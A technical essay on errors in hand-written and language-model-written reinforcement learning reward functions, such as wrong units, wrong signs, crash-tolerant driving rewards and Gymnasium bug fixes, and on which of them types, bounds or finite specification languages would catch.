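# Which flaws in reinforcement learning reward code a restricted specification language would have prevented

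## Reward code and the limits a language can place on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. The reward function computes this number. Engineers usually write this function by hand as ordinary code, and the trained agent tends to do whatever the code rewards, whether or not they intended it.

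Mistakes in reward code are easy to miss. A wrong sign, or an angle in degrees where the formula needs radians, does not crash the program, so training continues and the agent learns the wrong thing. One proposed remedy is a restricted specification language, a language for stating tasks or rewards that leaves out part of what a general-purpose language can express so that a machine can check the specification before training starts. Whether such a language would have prevented a given flaw depends on the kind of flaw, and often on what the language would have required the author to declare.

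### Policies, episodes and returns

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) models the task in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ that is above 0 and at most 1. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, arrives in a state s′ and receives the reward r(s, a, s′). The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Some states may be terminal, which means the task ends there.

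An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. With a discount factor, a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of one received now. Learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected return and have no other measure of success. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that this measure ranks all possible policies, and that a different measure generally gives a different ranking. The paper also counts the termination conditions, the discount factor and the length of a time step as parts of the full problem specification. A reward function that suits one set of these can fail under another.

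In practice, most reward code is written in Python. Gymnasium, a widely used Python library, provides a common interface between agents and the simulated worlds they train in. Its central function, `step()`, takes an action and returns an observation, a reward, two flags for the end of the episode and some diagnostic data. Gymnasium's *Env* page defines `terminated` as meaning that the agent has reached a terminal state, and `truncated` as meaning that something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the run short. Gymnasium's beginner tutorial, *Create a Custom Environment*, uses a small grid in which the agent walks to a target. One line inside `step()` sets the whole reward, which is 1 if the agent has reached the target and 0 otherwise.

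### What a Python reward is free to do

Nothing restricts that line, so it could open a file, draw a random number, or read any variable in the simulator. In Gymnasium, authors are expected to declare which observations and actions are valid, including any limits. In its pole-balancing task, for example, the first observed number, the cart's position, must stay within ±4.8. The reward only has to be something Python can convert to a floating-point number, including infinity. The interface once had a `reward_range` attribute for the minimum and maximum reward, but the maintainers deprecated it in July 2023, according to the release notes of Gymnasium (2024).

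Robotics code has the same freedom on a larger scale. The *Rewards* page of mjlab, a robot-training framework, describes the common pattern, in which each reward term is a Python function, or a class that keeps state between steps, and the framework multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results. A negative weight makes a term a penalty, so a term's sign and its formula can be in different files. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, a library of such terms for another robot simulator, the function with the comment "Penalize joint torques" returns a positive number, which becomes a penalty only when it is given a negative weight elsewhere.

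Each Isaac Lab term also receives the entire simulated environment as its input, and the facts a reader would most want to check appear only in comments. These include units, written as "[m]" or "[rad]", and the range of one term that rewards closeness to a target position. The comment gives that range as [0, 1), which excludes 1, but the code returns exactly 1 when the distance is zero. The error is harmless, but it shows that comments guarantee little when no tool compares them with the code.

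Language models now write much of this code, and they still write it as programs. *MLREF* (2026) prompts a model for a reward function that will compile under TorchScript, a subset of Python. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that screens each candidate with basic unit tests, which check that the function runs and that its output has the right shape and type. These tests reject functions that crash but not functions that return a wrong number in the right format.

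### Why no checker can settle everything

A better checker would read the code and work out what it can return, but no checker can do this for every program. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) shows that every nontrivial property of the set of values a program can produce is undecidable, meaning that no method can always determine from the program, correctly and in finite time, whether the set has that property. A property is trivial if it holds for every such set or for none.

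No checker can correctly determine, for every reward function, whether it can ever return more than 10. To see why, suppose such a checker existed. Pick any program P and write a reward function that runs P and then returns 11. This function returns 11 if P finishes and never returns anything if P runs forever, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program (the halting problem is undecidable), so the checker cannot exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Recursive Functions* gives the general proof by the same kind of reduction. It adds two practical properties that no procedure can decide for every program: whether the program always returns an output, and whether it correctly computes a given function.

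Banning endless loops from the language would not avoid this result. Rice showed that it still holds for programs that always finish, and even for the primitive recursive functions, roughly those computable by programs in which the number of rounds of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. In a modified version of the example, the reward function at step n runs P for n steps and returns 11 if P has finished by then and 0 if it has not. Every call now ends, but with no limit on n, deciding whether the reward ever exceeds 10 is still equivalent to deciding whether P finishes.

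Real computers have finite memory and real episodes have a last step, so a checker could in principle try every case. But a reward that reads six 64-bit numbers has 2³⁸⁴ possible inputs at a single step, too many to try one by one. A useful check has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, and no method does this reliably for arbitrary code.

Rice's paper also shows that, for some questions about programs, a systematic search can confirm every "yes" but no method can confirm every "no". If a program ever produces the number k, running it on more and more inputs will eventually reveal this. No comparable method can confirm every case in which a program never produces k. Similarly, testing a reward function can reveal a bad value, but passing the tests does not prove that there is none.

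Checking is still possible despite these limits. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. A checker can also accept only the programs it can prove correct, though it then rejects some correct ones. Questions about the text itself, such as whether it contains a division sign, are easy to answer. A restricted language makes use of these possibilities by limiting how authors can write, so that the check always gives an answer.

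### Three ways to restrict the language

Types are the mildest restriction. A type is a label on a value that limits which operations the language accepts on it. Python's types separate numbers from text, and TorchScript's separate single numbers from arrays, but neither separates metres from radians. A reward language could have a type for each unit and reject code that adds a length to an angle. Because the check compares labels and never runs the formula, it is fast and always finishes. However, it cannot detect a wrong label, such as a reading in degrees that the author has marked as radians.

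A bound is a proven lower and upper limit on a reward term or on a return. The checker finds it by carrying the input ranges that the author declares through the formula. If a speed lies between 0 and 2 m/s, three times that speed lies between 0 and 6 m/s. The square of a speed with no declared limit has no upper bound, so a language that enforces bounds would reject it. Some authors already limit terms by hand; one Isaac Lab term caps each joint's excess speed at 1 rad/s, with a comment that this avoids huge penalties. The method can be too cautious. When x lies between 0 and 2, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as independent.

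Requiring a finite or otherwise decidable structure restricts the author most. In a finite language, the author describes the task as a fixed number of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move, so the checker can examine every stage. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) lists several such formal languages, including regular expressions, temporal logics and reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read events and emit rewards. All of them work from a fixed list of yes-or-no facts about the environment, such as "the robot is at the dock". A language can also be decidable without being finite. For example, procedures exist that settle every question about formulas built only from addition, comparison and logical connectives over the real numbers. These restrictions reduce the range of rewards an author can express. Toro Icarte and colleagues note, for example,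 that a finite-state description cannot give a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state, if that count has no limit.

### Four verdicts

A flaw can receive one of four verdicts under a given restriction, and the same flaw may fare differently under types than under bounds.

- *Cannot be written*: the language has no expression for the flaw. A reward language with no access to the clock cannot contain a reward that depends on the time of day.
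- *Rejected*: the author can write the flaw, but the check refuses the text whatever the author has declared. A language that demands a value for both branches of every "if" refuses a reward that leaves one branch blank.
- *Caught if declared*: the check refuses the flaw only if the author has declared the relevant fact, and declared it truthfully. A checker can stop someone from adding feet to metres, but only if somebody has labelled the reading in feet as feet.
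- *Not caught*: the flaw passes, even when every declaration the language allows is present and true.

The difference between *rejected* and *caught if declared* matters most to anyone deciding whether to adopt a language. The language prevents a *rejected* flaw however careless the author is. For a flaw that is *caught if declared*, part of the work moves from the formula to the declarations, where the author can still make mistakes.

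### The running example

A delivery robot in a simulator starts 10 m from a dock and has to bring a parcel there. It takes a step every 0.1 s. The episode stops when the robot docks, when it collides with something, or after 500 steps, which is 50 seconds. Docking and collision are terminal states, while the step limit is a truncation. This is the reward function:

```python
def reward(sim):
    r = 0.0
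    r += 1.0 * sim.speed              # speed, m/s
    r -= 0.5 * sim.heading_error      # heading: meant for radians, gets degrees
    r += 0.1 * sim.energy             # energy, joules: should be minus
    r += 1.0 / sim.distance           # distance to the dock, metres
    r -= 0.2                          # time
    if sim.docked:
        r += 10.0                     # docking
    return r                          # a collision adds nothing
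```

The heading error is the angle between the robot's direction and the direction of the dock, always taken as positive, and the energy is what the motors used during the step. All amounts are per step. By default, mjlab also multiplies each term by the length of the step, but this code does not. A robot that drives straight to the dock at a steady 1 m/s takes 100 steps, so over the episode it gains 100 from the speed line, loses 20 to the time line and gains 10 for docking. These totals leave out the other lines.

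The heading line has the wrong unit and the energy line has the wrong sign. Comments mark both errors here, but real code would have no such comments. The code also reads distance and heading from the simulator's exact dock position, which a robot in a real building would have to estimate from its sensors. The function does not measure damage to the parcel. The speed, heading and distance lines describe how the robot should travel rather than whether the parcel arrived, so they are reward shaping, which is extra reward added to guide learning. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged.

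Each later section works with the lines it names and ignores the rest.

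## Collecting flaws from audits and giving each a verdict

The errors in the delivery robot's reward are deliberate. Evidence about real reward code comes from researchers who review published rewards or inspect code written by language models, and from maintainers who fix bugs that users report.

To give a flaw a verdict, an auditor has to know what the code computes and have evidence, such as documentation or a later correction, of what its author intended it to compute. Checking the code's text will not help if the simulator is faulty or the author's intention is mistaken.

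### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on autonomous driving published between 2017 and 2020. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from specialist driving venues. For ten of the papers they tried to reconstruct the whole task, including how episodes end and how long a step lasts, mostly by writing to the authors.

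Four of their eight checks detect definite problems: shaping with no guarantee that it is safe, an outcome ranking that people would reject, an unacceptable tolerance for risk, and loopholes that show up in trained behaviour. The other four give warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes the reward counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping, and two more arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, for overtaking, or for steering straight. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the 13 came from the ten papers that the team studied closely, and none of those eight papers identified which terms were shaping and which measured success. A language that allows only safe forms of shaping would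 need that information from whoever writes the reward.

Knox and colleagues tested how the rewards rank outcomes by comparing two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

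The 2019 reward of Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka shows how this happens. Every 0.1 seconds, it adds the car's speed in metres per second, capped at 5, and subtracts 0.1 for time. A collision subtracts 10, about what the car gains in a fifth of a second at 5 m/s. On a 125 m route at that speed, a car that crashes halfway has driven for 125 steps. It gains 625 for speed and loses 12.5 for time, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving its lane, for a total of 601.5. A car that stays parked until the 50-second limit gets −50.

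The delivery robot's reward fails the same test. On the speed, time and docking lines alone, a robot that drives at 1 m/s and collides halfway gets 50 − 10 = 40, while a robot that never moves gets −100.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each one accepts. They compared staying parked with a gamble in which the trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. At one value of p, the indifference point, both options have the same expected return. Writing G for the return of a trip, without discounting, this means

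G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

and therefore

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Trying to cross and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the probability of a successful crossing, p, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing covers about 20 m and each crash half of that, so at this rate the car drives about 110 m per collision. A car that averages more than that between crashes has a higher expected return than one that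 stays where it is.

The most cautious of the nine rewards has its indifference point at about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be acceptable under this reward. These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine tasks is a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply. But the gap is so wide that more careful assumptions are unlikely to close it.

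A low collision penalty can help early in training, because an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked and never improve if the penalty is too high. But a permanently low penalty makes the reward code specify the wrong task. Knox and colleagues say designers can instead start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

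Types would not catch any of this, because every quantity in these rewards can have the correct unit. Bounds on individual terms would not either, since a collision penalty of 10 is an ordinary number. The flaw is in how the terms add up over a whole trip. Its verdict is *caught if declared* at best, and only in a language where the author can state that a crash must rank below staying parked and the checker can compute both returns. To check the tolerance for risk, the author would also have to declare an acceptable distance per collision.

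### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

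Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the goal was known in advance, the researchers could compute the best policy under each submitted reward and compare it with the intended policy.

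In 53% of cases the reward failed this comparison for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this sensible-looking ranking is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. The researchers traced most such errors to scoring each situation by how good it is, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

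Trial and error did not reliably lead participants to choose the best reward they had tried either. The researchers retrained agents on every reward participants had tried, using three standard learning algorithms. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

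Four numbers between −1 and 1 pass any check of types or bounds. But the researchers could find the bad rewards by computing the best policy, because the grid is small and finite. A language with a finite structure could allow the same kind of check before training, if the author also states the goal separately from the reward.

### Reward code written by language models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines reward functions that a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each reward function is written in Python and receives the agent's view, the number identifying the action it took, and a dictionary of named facts such as what the agent is carrying. The researchers read the functions and described the recurring failures without counting them.

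Reward flooding is a recurring failure in which small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time, while agents with a hand-written reward completed it every time. Another function gave 0.01 for each step on which the agent held the key and 0.25 once for opening the door, so holding the key for 25 steps added as much reward as opening the door.

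Other functions misused the interface. The environment numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some functions mapped the numbers to the wrong actions. Some read fields that the documentation does not list. Python does not always report such an error. The generated code that Wang and colleagues print looks up one field with an empty string as the fallback. If the field were missing, the agent would never receive the bonuses that depend on it.

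A third, rarer failure was a bonus too small to influence learning.

The interface errors are the easiest to prevent. A language with a fixed list of field names rejects any other name. If actions have names such as `turn_left` instead of numbers, an author cannot write 0 for the wrong action. The environment's author supplies the lists of field and action names once, so the people who write rewards for it don't have to declare anything.

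Flooding is harder to catch because the problem is the total bonus over an episode, and a limit on the bonus at each step would allow 0.02. The flaw is *caught if declared*, when the author states that all the bonuses together must stay below the reward for success. A bonus that is too small is *not caught*, because the threshold depends on the learning algorithm.

Wang and colleagues already ran the generated code in a restricted setting that allowed only a few built-in functions and a small mathematics library. Later in the study, this setting rejected 11 attempts by another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to import other modules. The restriction prevents reward code from accessing the file system, but it allows a function that rewards walking in circles, because that function uses only addition.

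A better prompt also helped the models use the interface correctly. The researchers gave Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a description that listed every action code and every available field. An automated check found no undocumented fields or invalid action codes in any of the first or final functions the team evaluated. This weakens the case for a restricted language where a complete description is available, since the description seems to prevent many of the same errors. However, the check looks for codes that do not exist, so it would accept a function that uses 0 to mean "move right" when 0 is the valid code for a different action. Named actions would prevent that error.

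A clean interface also didn't guarantee a good reward. With the complete description, agents trained on the models' first attempts at a reward had average success rates between 52% and 99.5%, depending on the model and the task.

### Sorting the fixes in Gymnasium's robot tasks

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium and a set of robot tasks that run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The tasks date from 2016, and at least hundreds of papers have used them. Version 5 of the tasks, released with Gymnasium 1.0.0, corrected several errors in the reward code. These errors are useful for practising verdicts because they were in running code and the corrections show what the maintainers wanted.

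The table below lists four of them. The contact cost has two rows because two faults can produce it. The last column covers rules about how the author must organise the reward.

| Flaw | Types | Bounds | Rules about structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health bonus goes to unhealthy robots | Not caught | Not caught | Caught if declared |
| Contact cost always zero, fault in the reward code | Not caught | Rejected, if the language forbids unmarked constants | Caught if declared |
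| Contact cost always zero, fault in the simulator | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Log entry holds the wrong cost | Caught if declared | Not caught | Cannot be written |
| Log entry lacks its weight | Caught if declared | Caught if declared | Cannot be written |

**The health bonus.** According to Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the four-legged Ant robot should receive a reward of 1 for each step on which it is healthy, which mainly means that its torso is between 0.2 and 1 m above the ground. Earlier versions gave this bonus on every step, healthy or not. By default an unhealthy step ends the episode, so a robot that fell received at most one extra bonus, but the maintainers report that the correction made learning faster.

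Types do not help, because earned and unearned bonuses have the same type. Bounds do not help either, because the term stays between 0 and 1 in both cases. A checker needs a separate statement that the bonus is zero whenever the robot is unhealthy, and reward code whose conditions it can analyse. It could then find that the code contradicts the statement. A language that requires a value for every way an episode can end would also help, because the author would have to write down what the robot receives when it falls.

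The **contact cost** should penalise large contact forces, but in version 4 of the two-legged Humanoid task it was always zero. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page calls this a bug in one place and says in another that version 4 had removed the term.

An ordinary bound would not catch a penalty that is stuck at zero, because zero satisfies every upper limit. But a checker that computes ranges would find that the term can take only one value. A language could reject all such terms unless the author marks them as constant. The delivery robot's time penalty of 0.2, for example, would need this mark. If the term is missing from the code, the checker has no range to compute, and only a separate list of required terms would reveal the gap.

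The same symptom can arise with correct reward code. GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers the Ant agent observes were always zero. These were the contact forces, and other users found that the fault appeared with version 2.0 of the simulator. The reward formula was right but received zeros. Running the simulator and looking at the values reveals the flaw, but a checker that reads the formula and the declared range of the forces would find nothing wrong, so the verdict is *not caught*.

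Under the Ant's current default settings, the contact cost is 0.0005 times the sum of the squares of 78 force readings, each limited to between −1 and 1. It therefore never exceeds 0.039 per step, compared with a health bonus of 1. An engineer watching the total reward would hardly notice if a term this small disappeared.

Gymnasium logs each part of the reward separately so that engineers can see what drives the total. In the Ant task, the entry for the control cost, which penalises large motor commands, sometimes held the contact cost instead. This didn't affect the agent's reward, but anyone who used the log to adjust the reward weights was looking at the wrong number.

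Once the code has multiplied the two costs by their weights, both are plain amounts of reward, so types separate them only if the author gives each cost its own type. Bounds fail because the control cost can be anything from 0 to 4 per step, and the contact cost, at no more than 0.039, always falls within that range.

**The missing weight.** Farama Foundation's *Pusher* page records that, in a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the logged control cost lacked its weight of 0.1, so the log showed ten times the true cost. The arm has seven motor commands, each between −2 and 2, so the sum of their squares can reach 28 and the weighted cost 2.8. If the author declares 2.8 as the limit for the log entry, the checker finds that the unweighted value can exceed it. Types also catch the error if the author has declared the weight as a conversion from squared torque to reward.

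Both logging errors would be impossible in a language where the author only lists named terms and the framework computes both the total and the log from that list. This rule would add little work, since authors already write robotics rewards as lists of terms.

Two further bugs concern when the code computes the reward. The arm's distance terms used positions from before the physics step instead of after it. In a maze task, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics library, the code moved the goal before it computed the reward, so the reward was always zero in tasks that continue after the goal is reached. A framework that calls the reward function itself, after the physics step and before any reset, prevents the maze bug. It also prevents the arm bug if the function receives only the new state. But potential-based shaping also needs the old state, and a language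 that provides both states lets an author use the wrong one.

### Unit and sign errors that the audits do not count

None of these sources counts unit or sign errors, so they cannot show how common such errors are in published rewards. Knox and colleagues' eight checks do not compare a paper's units or signs with those in its code. Wang and colleagues grouped failures without reporting how often each occurred, and the Gymnasium fixes include only bugs that somebody noticed. Tuning and the way audits work both tend to hide unit and sign errors, so these errors may not be rare.

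Tuning can hide an error without removing it. With its angle in degrees, the delivery robot's heading line subtracts 5 per step when the robot is 10° off course, instead of about 0.09, while driving at 1 m/s adds only 1. In training, the robot would probably learn to prioritize its heading too much. An engineer who notices this and lowers the weight until the robot drives well will end up near 0.009, which gives almost the intended penalty. The code still has the wrong unit, but the robot's behaviour no longer reveals the error. If someone then copies the weight into a program that uses radians, the penalty there will be about 57 times too weak.

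A wrong sign can survive in a similar way. The delivery robot gains reward for using energy, and an engineer who sees it wasting power may find and correct the plus sign, or may only reduce the term's weight until the waste stops. In the second case, the published reward contains a term with the wrong sign and almost no effect. Knox and colleagues suggest that tuning also explains why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, because designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. The flaws that remain in published work are therefore disproportionately those that do not visibly spoil training.

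Reading papers instead of code hides these errors too. A formula in a paper usually shows what the authors meant to compute. If the paper describes a penalty but the program adds it instead of subtracting it, someone reading only the paper won't see the error. Many papers also leave out the facts needed to check units. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the full problem specification, and for at least two of the ten, the auditors had to ask the authors about the unit of speed. Some papers' rewards used km/h and others m/s, and one used degrees where another used radians.

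One of the ten may contain an error of scale. The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 for each metre of progress. Collision damage, which ranges from 0 to 1 according to the audit, has a weight of 0.00002. On these figures, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving 0.02 mm. The weight would be more plausible if the program measured damage in much larger numbers, but this can only be checked in the code.

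Documentation is no substitute for the code either. The Ant page gives the unit of several angular velocities as "angle (rad)", when it should be radians per second. The Humanoid page states that a simulation frame lasts 0.001 seconds, then uses 0.003 in the next calculation. The robot's forward reward is distance divided by time, so a reader who used the first figure would overestimate the reward by a factor of three. The appendix to the audit by Knox and colleagues also prints a crash return of −515.71 for one reward, although the formula gives about −2,342. The indifference point printed below it matches the correct value, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

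A task's code can also change while its name stays the same. *Meta-World+* (2025) compared learning algorithms across past versions of the rewards in a robotics benchmark and found that results were not consistent between versions. In the discussion of the Ant's missing contact forces, one user asked whether published results from the affected versions could still be trusted. Another replied that methods tested on the same version were still comparable with each other, but not with results from earlier simulators. An auditor therefore has to record the versions of both the simulator and the reward code.

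## Catching unit and sign errors with types

In a language with units-of-measure types, each number's type includes its unit, and the type checker determines before training whether a reward formula combines units correctly.

### Units as lists of exponents

Such a checker represents each unit as a list of the exponents of a few base units. If the base units are the metre, kilogram and second, the unit of speed, m/s, is (1, 0, −1). The unit of energy, the joule, is kg·m²/s², or (2, 1, −2).

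Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing subtracts one from the other. Energy divided by distance has the unit (2, 1, −2) − (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, −2), which is the unit of force. Squaring doubles every exponent, and taking a square root halves every exponent. The checker reports an error when code adds, subtracts or compares quantities whose lists differ. Functions such as the logarithm accept only pure numbers, whose exponents are all zero.

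Dimension exponents alone cannot distinguish feet from metres, because both are lengths. *Osprey* (Jiang and Su, 2006) presents a checker for C programs that also stores a conversion factor with each unit. In one piece of test code, the checker found a function that converted miles to metres by multiplying by 1,682, when a mile is about 1,609 metres.

### Inferring the missing units

Programmers do not have to label every variable with a unit. The checker assigns an unknown unit to each unlabelled variable, turns every operation into an equation between units, and solves the equations. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) illustrates this with the position of a thrown object, x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀. Suppose the programmer labels x in metres, v₀ in m/s and a in m/s². Every term in the sum must be in metres, so t must be in seconds and x₀ in metres. The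 term ½at² is then also in metres, and the formula passes. If the programmer had labelled a in m/s by mistake, ½at² would be in metre-seconds, the equations would have no solution, and the checker would report an error.

Multiplying quantities adds the exponents of their units, so these equations are linear, and standard methods always either solve them or show that no solution exists. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the check ignores the values that the program computes. But if a loop squares a length an unknown number of times, the result has no single unit, and Osprey may report a false alarm.

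Andrew Kennedy's research in the 1990s extended inference to functions that work with any unit. For example, a function that squares its input returns a result in the square of the input's unit. His method is the basis of the units in F#, a general-purpose programming language. In F#, a number with a unit has a different type from an ordinary number, so adding units to one function means adding them wherever the code calls it. Danish and colleagues wanted a checker that programmers could adopt gradually in existing Fortran programs. Their tool collects the equations from a whole module, solves them together, and suggests a small set of variables for the programmer to label.

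### Unit checkers on real code

*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) presents Phriky-Units, a tool that checks robot software for inconsistent units without requiring programmers to label units in their code. It works on C++ programs that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of shared robotics software. The ROS documentation fixes the units of many standard fields, such as m/s for a robot's velocity. The researchers spent three to four days recording the units of 246 such fields and function results, and the tool carries these units through any program that uses them.

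They ran the tool on 213 open-source systems with 934,124 lines of code and judged each of its 217 reports by hand. A report counts as high-confidence when the tool has complete units for the quantities that clash. Of the 46 high-confidence reports, 40 were correct (87%), compared with 64 of the other 171 (37%).

The 87% is the share of reports that were correct. The researchers could not measure how many errors the tool missed, because nobody knows how many the code contains. A correct report also does not always mean that the robot misbehaves. In 33 of the 40 cases, a variable held values in more than one unit, which can happen when a programmer reuses a temporary variable. Of the other seven, five added mismatched units and two compared them. When the team asked ten robotics researchers whether the inconsistencies in eight examples were problems, 56% of the answers were yes, 34% were maybe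 and 10% were no. At least one report led to a repair. A robot's distance calculation added metres to square metres, and the developers fixed it as soon as the team asked about it.

The 217 reports came from 11% of the systems (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017, *Phriky-Units*). Since 113 of the reports were false alarms, the share of systems with a real inconsistency may be smaller.

The low-confidence figure is more relevant to reward code. A typical reward is a sum of terms, each multiplied by a bare number, and Phriky-Units treats the unit of a bare number as unknown. It would therefore report a mismatch between two weighted terms with low confidence, if at all. Nine of its 29 low-confidence reports of mismatched additions were correct.

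Osprey found two previously unknown errors in mechanical-engineering code, and the developers confirmed both. One was a function call that swapped an angle and an angular velocity. The developers had missed it because they tested the function with random numbers. Osprey relies on labels from the code's author, and the four engineering programs needed roughly one label for every 30 to 40 words of code.

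### The heading in degrees

The delivery robot's heading line receives degrees instead of radians, so the penalty for a 10° error is 5.0 per step when it should be 0.087. Plain dimensional analysis doesn't catch this mistake because both units have an exponent of zero for every dimension. An angle in radians is an arc length divided by the radius, so the metres cancel and leave a pure number, and a degree is also a pure number, π/180.

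A checker therefore has to distinguish degrees from radians in some other way. Osprey uses conversion factors to do this, and reports an error when a program assigns a value in degrees to a variable in radians. Phriky-Units treats the radian as a pure number in multiplication but does not allow adding it to anything with a different unit.

The checker can catch the heading error only if the simulator's output is labelled as degrees and the weight of 0.5 as reward per radian. It then rejects the line because their product differs from plain reward by a factor of π/180. If either label is missing, the error can pass. Osprey treats unlabelled constants as pure numbers, and Jiang and Su warn that it may miss a mix-up of degrees and radians if either side has no label. A false label also lets the error pass, so the verdict is *caught if declared*.

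The simulator's label at least has to be written only once, as with the ROS fields, and every reward function for that simulator can then use it. A language could also convert units automatically instead of rejecting the line, but Jiang and Su point out that if a formula that turns feet into metres already contains the factor 0.3048, the tool cannot determine whether the programmer has done the conversion.

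### Weights that make any sum pass

The unit check is useless unless each weight in the reward has a declared unit, which is easy to leave out. A weight converts a physical quantity into reward. If the checker infers the weights' units instead, it can give the speed weight the unit "reward per m/s" and the heading weight "reward per degree", so every term comes out as reward. Any other weighted sum would pass in the same way.

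Danish and colleagues describe the same loophole in ordinary formulas. If someone wrote ½at instead of ½at² in the thrown-object formula, a checker that could give any number any unit would assign seconds to the ½ and accept the mistake. Under Kennedy's rule, which F# follows, every number written in the code is unitless unless the programmer labels it with a unit, except zero, which can take any unit.

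This rule closes the loophole, but it rejects nearly every reward. The speed term stays in m/s and the energy term in joules, so adding them is an error even when the reward is what the author wanted. The author has to label each weight with a unit. F# also has a wildcard label that lets the compiler infer a number's unit, and a reward language would have to leave that out. Danish and colleagues' tool has no labels for individual numbers. Inside a function, a number can have a unit only if the author assigns it, on its own, to a variable with a declared unit, so each weight in a reward would become a named constant.

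The delivery robot needs four such constants, with units of reward per m/s for speed, reward per radian for heading, reward per joule for energy, and reward times metres for the distance line, which divides by the distance. With these units declared, the checker would also catch a later change to the simulator's units, such as a switch from m/s to km/h.

An author can still silence the error by relabelling the heading weight as reward per degree, which leaves the penalty at 5.0. No unit check can detect this mistake, because the units are consistent and only the weight is badly chosen.

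Labels can also separate one-off rewards from rates. Some frameworks, such as mjlab, multiply every reward term by the step length by default. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this would shrink the docking reward from 10 to 1. If the framework accepts only terms in reward per second, it will reject a docking reward labelled as a one-off amount.

### Money as the common unit

The labels make each weight's unit explicit, but "reward" has no meaning outside the program, so nobody can look up how much reward to subtract per joule. Knox and colleagues suggest using money instead. The reward for a trip would be the change in expected net profit for everyone it affects, with outcomes that have no market price valued at what people are willing to pay for them. Official figures exist even for some of the outcomes that are hardest to price. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention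 of one death at $11.6 million, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Jiang and Su expect that adding the dollar to a unit checker as another base unit would be straightforward.

If reward is measured in money, its weights become prices that people can compare with real ones. If the delivery robot's reward values docking at $10 and each joule at $0.10, then a kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 million joules, is valued at $360,000. An engineer would notice that something is wrong, but the type checker would accept the weight because dollars per joule is the correct unit. Pricing also exposes shaping terms. An author who tries to price the line that rewards facing the dock will find that nobody pays for this, because it is not an outcome.

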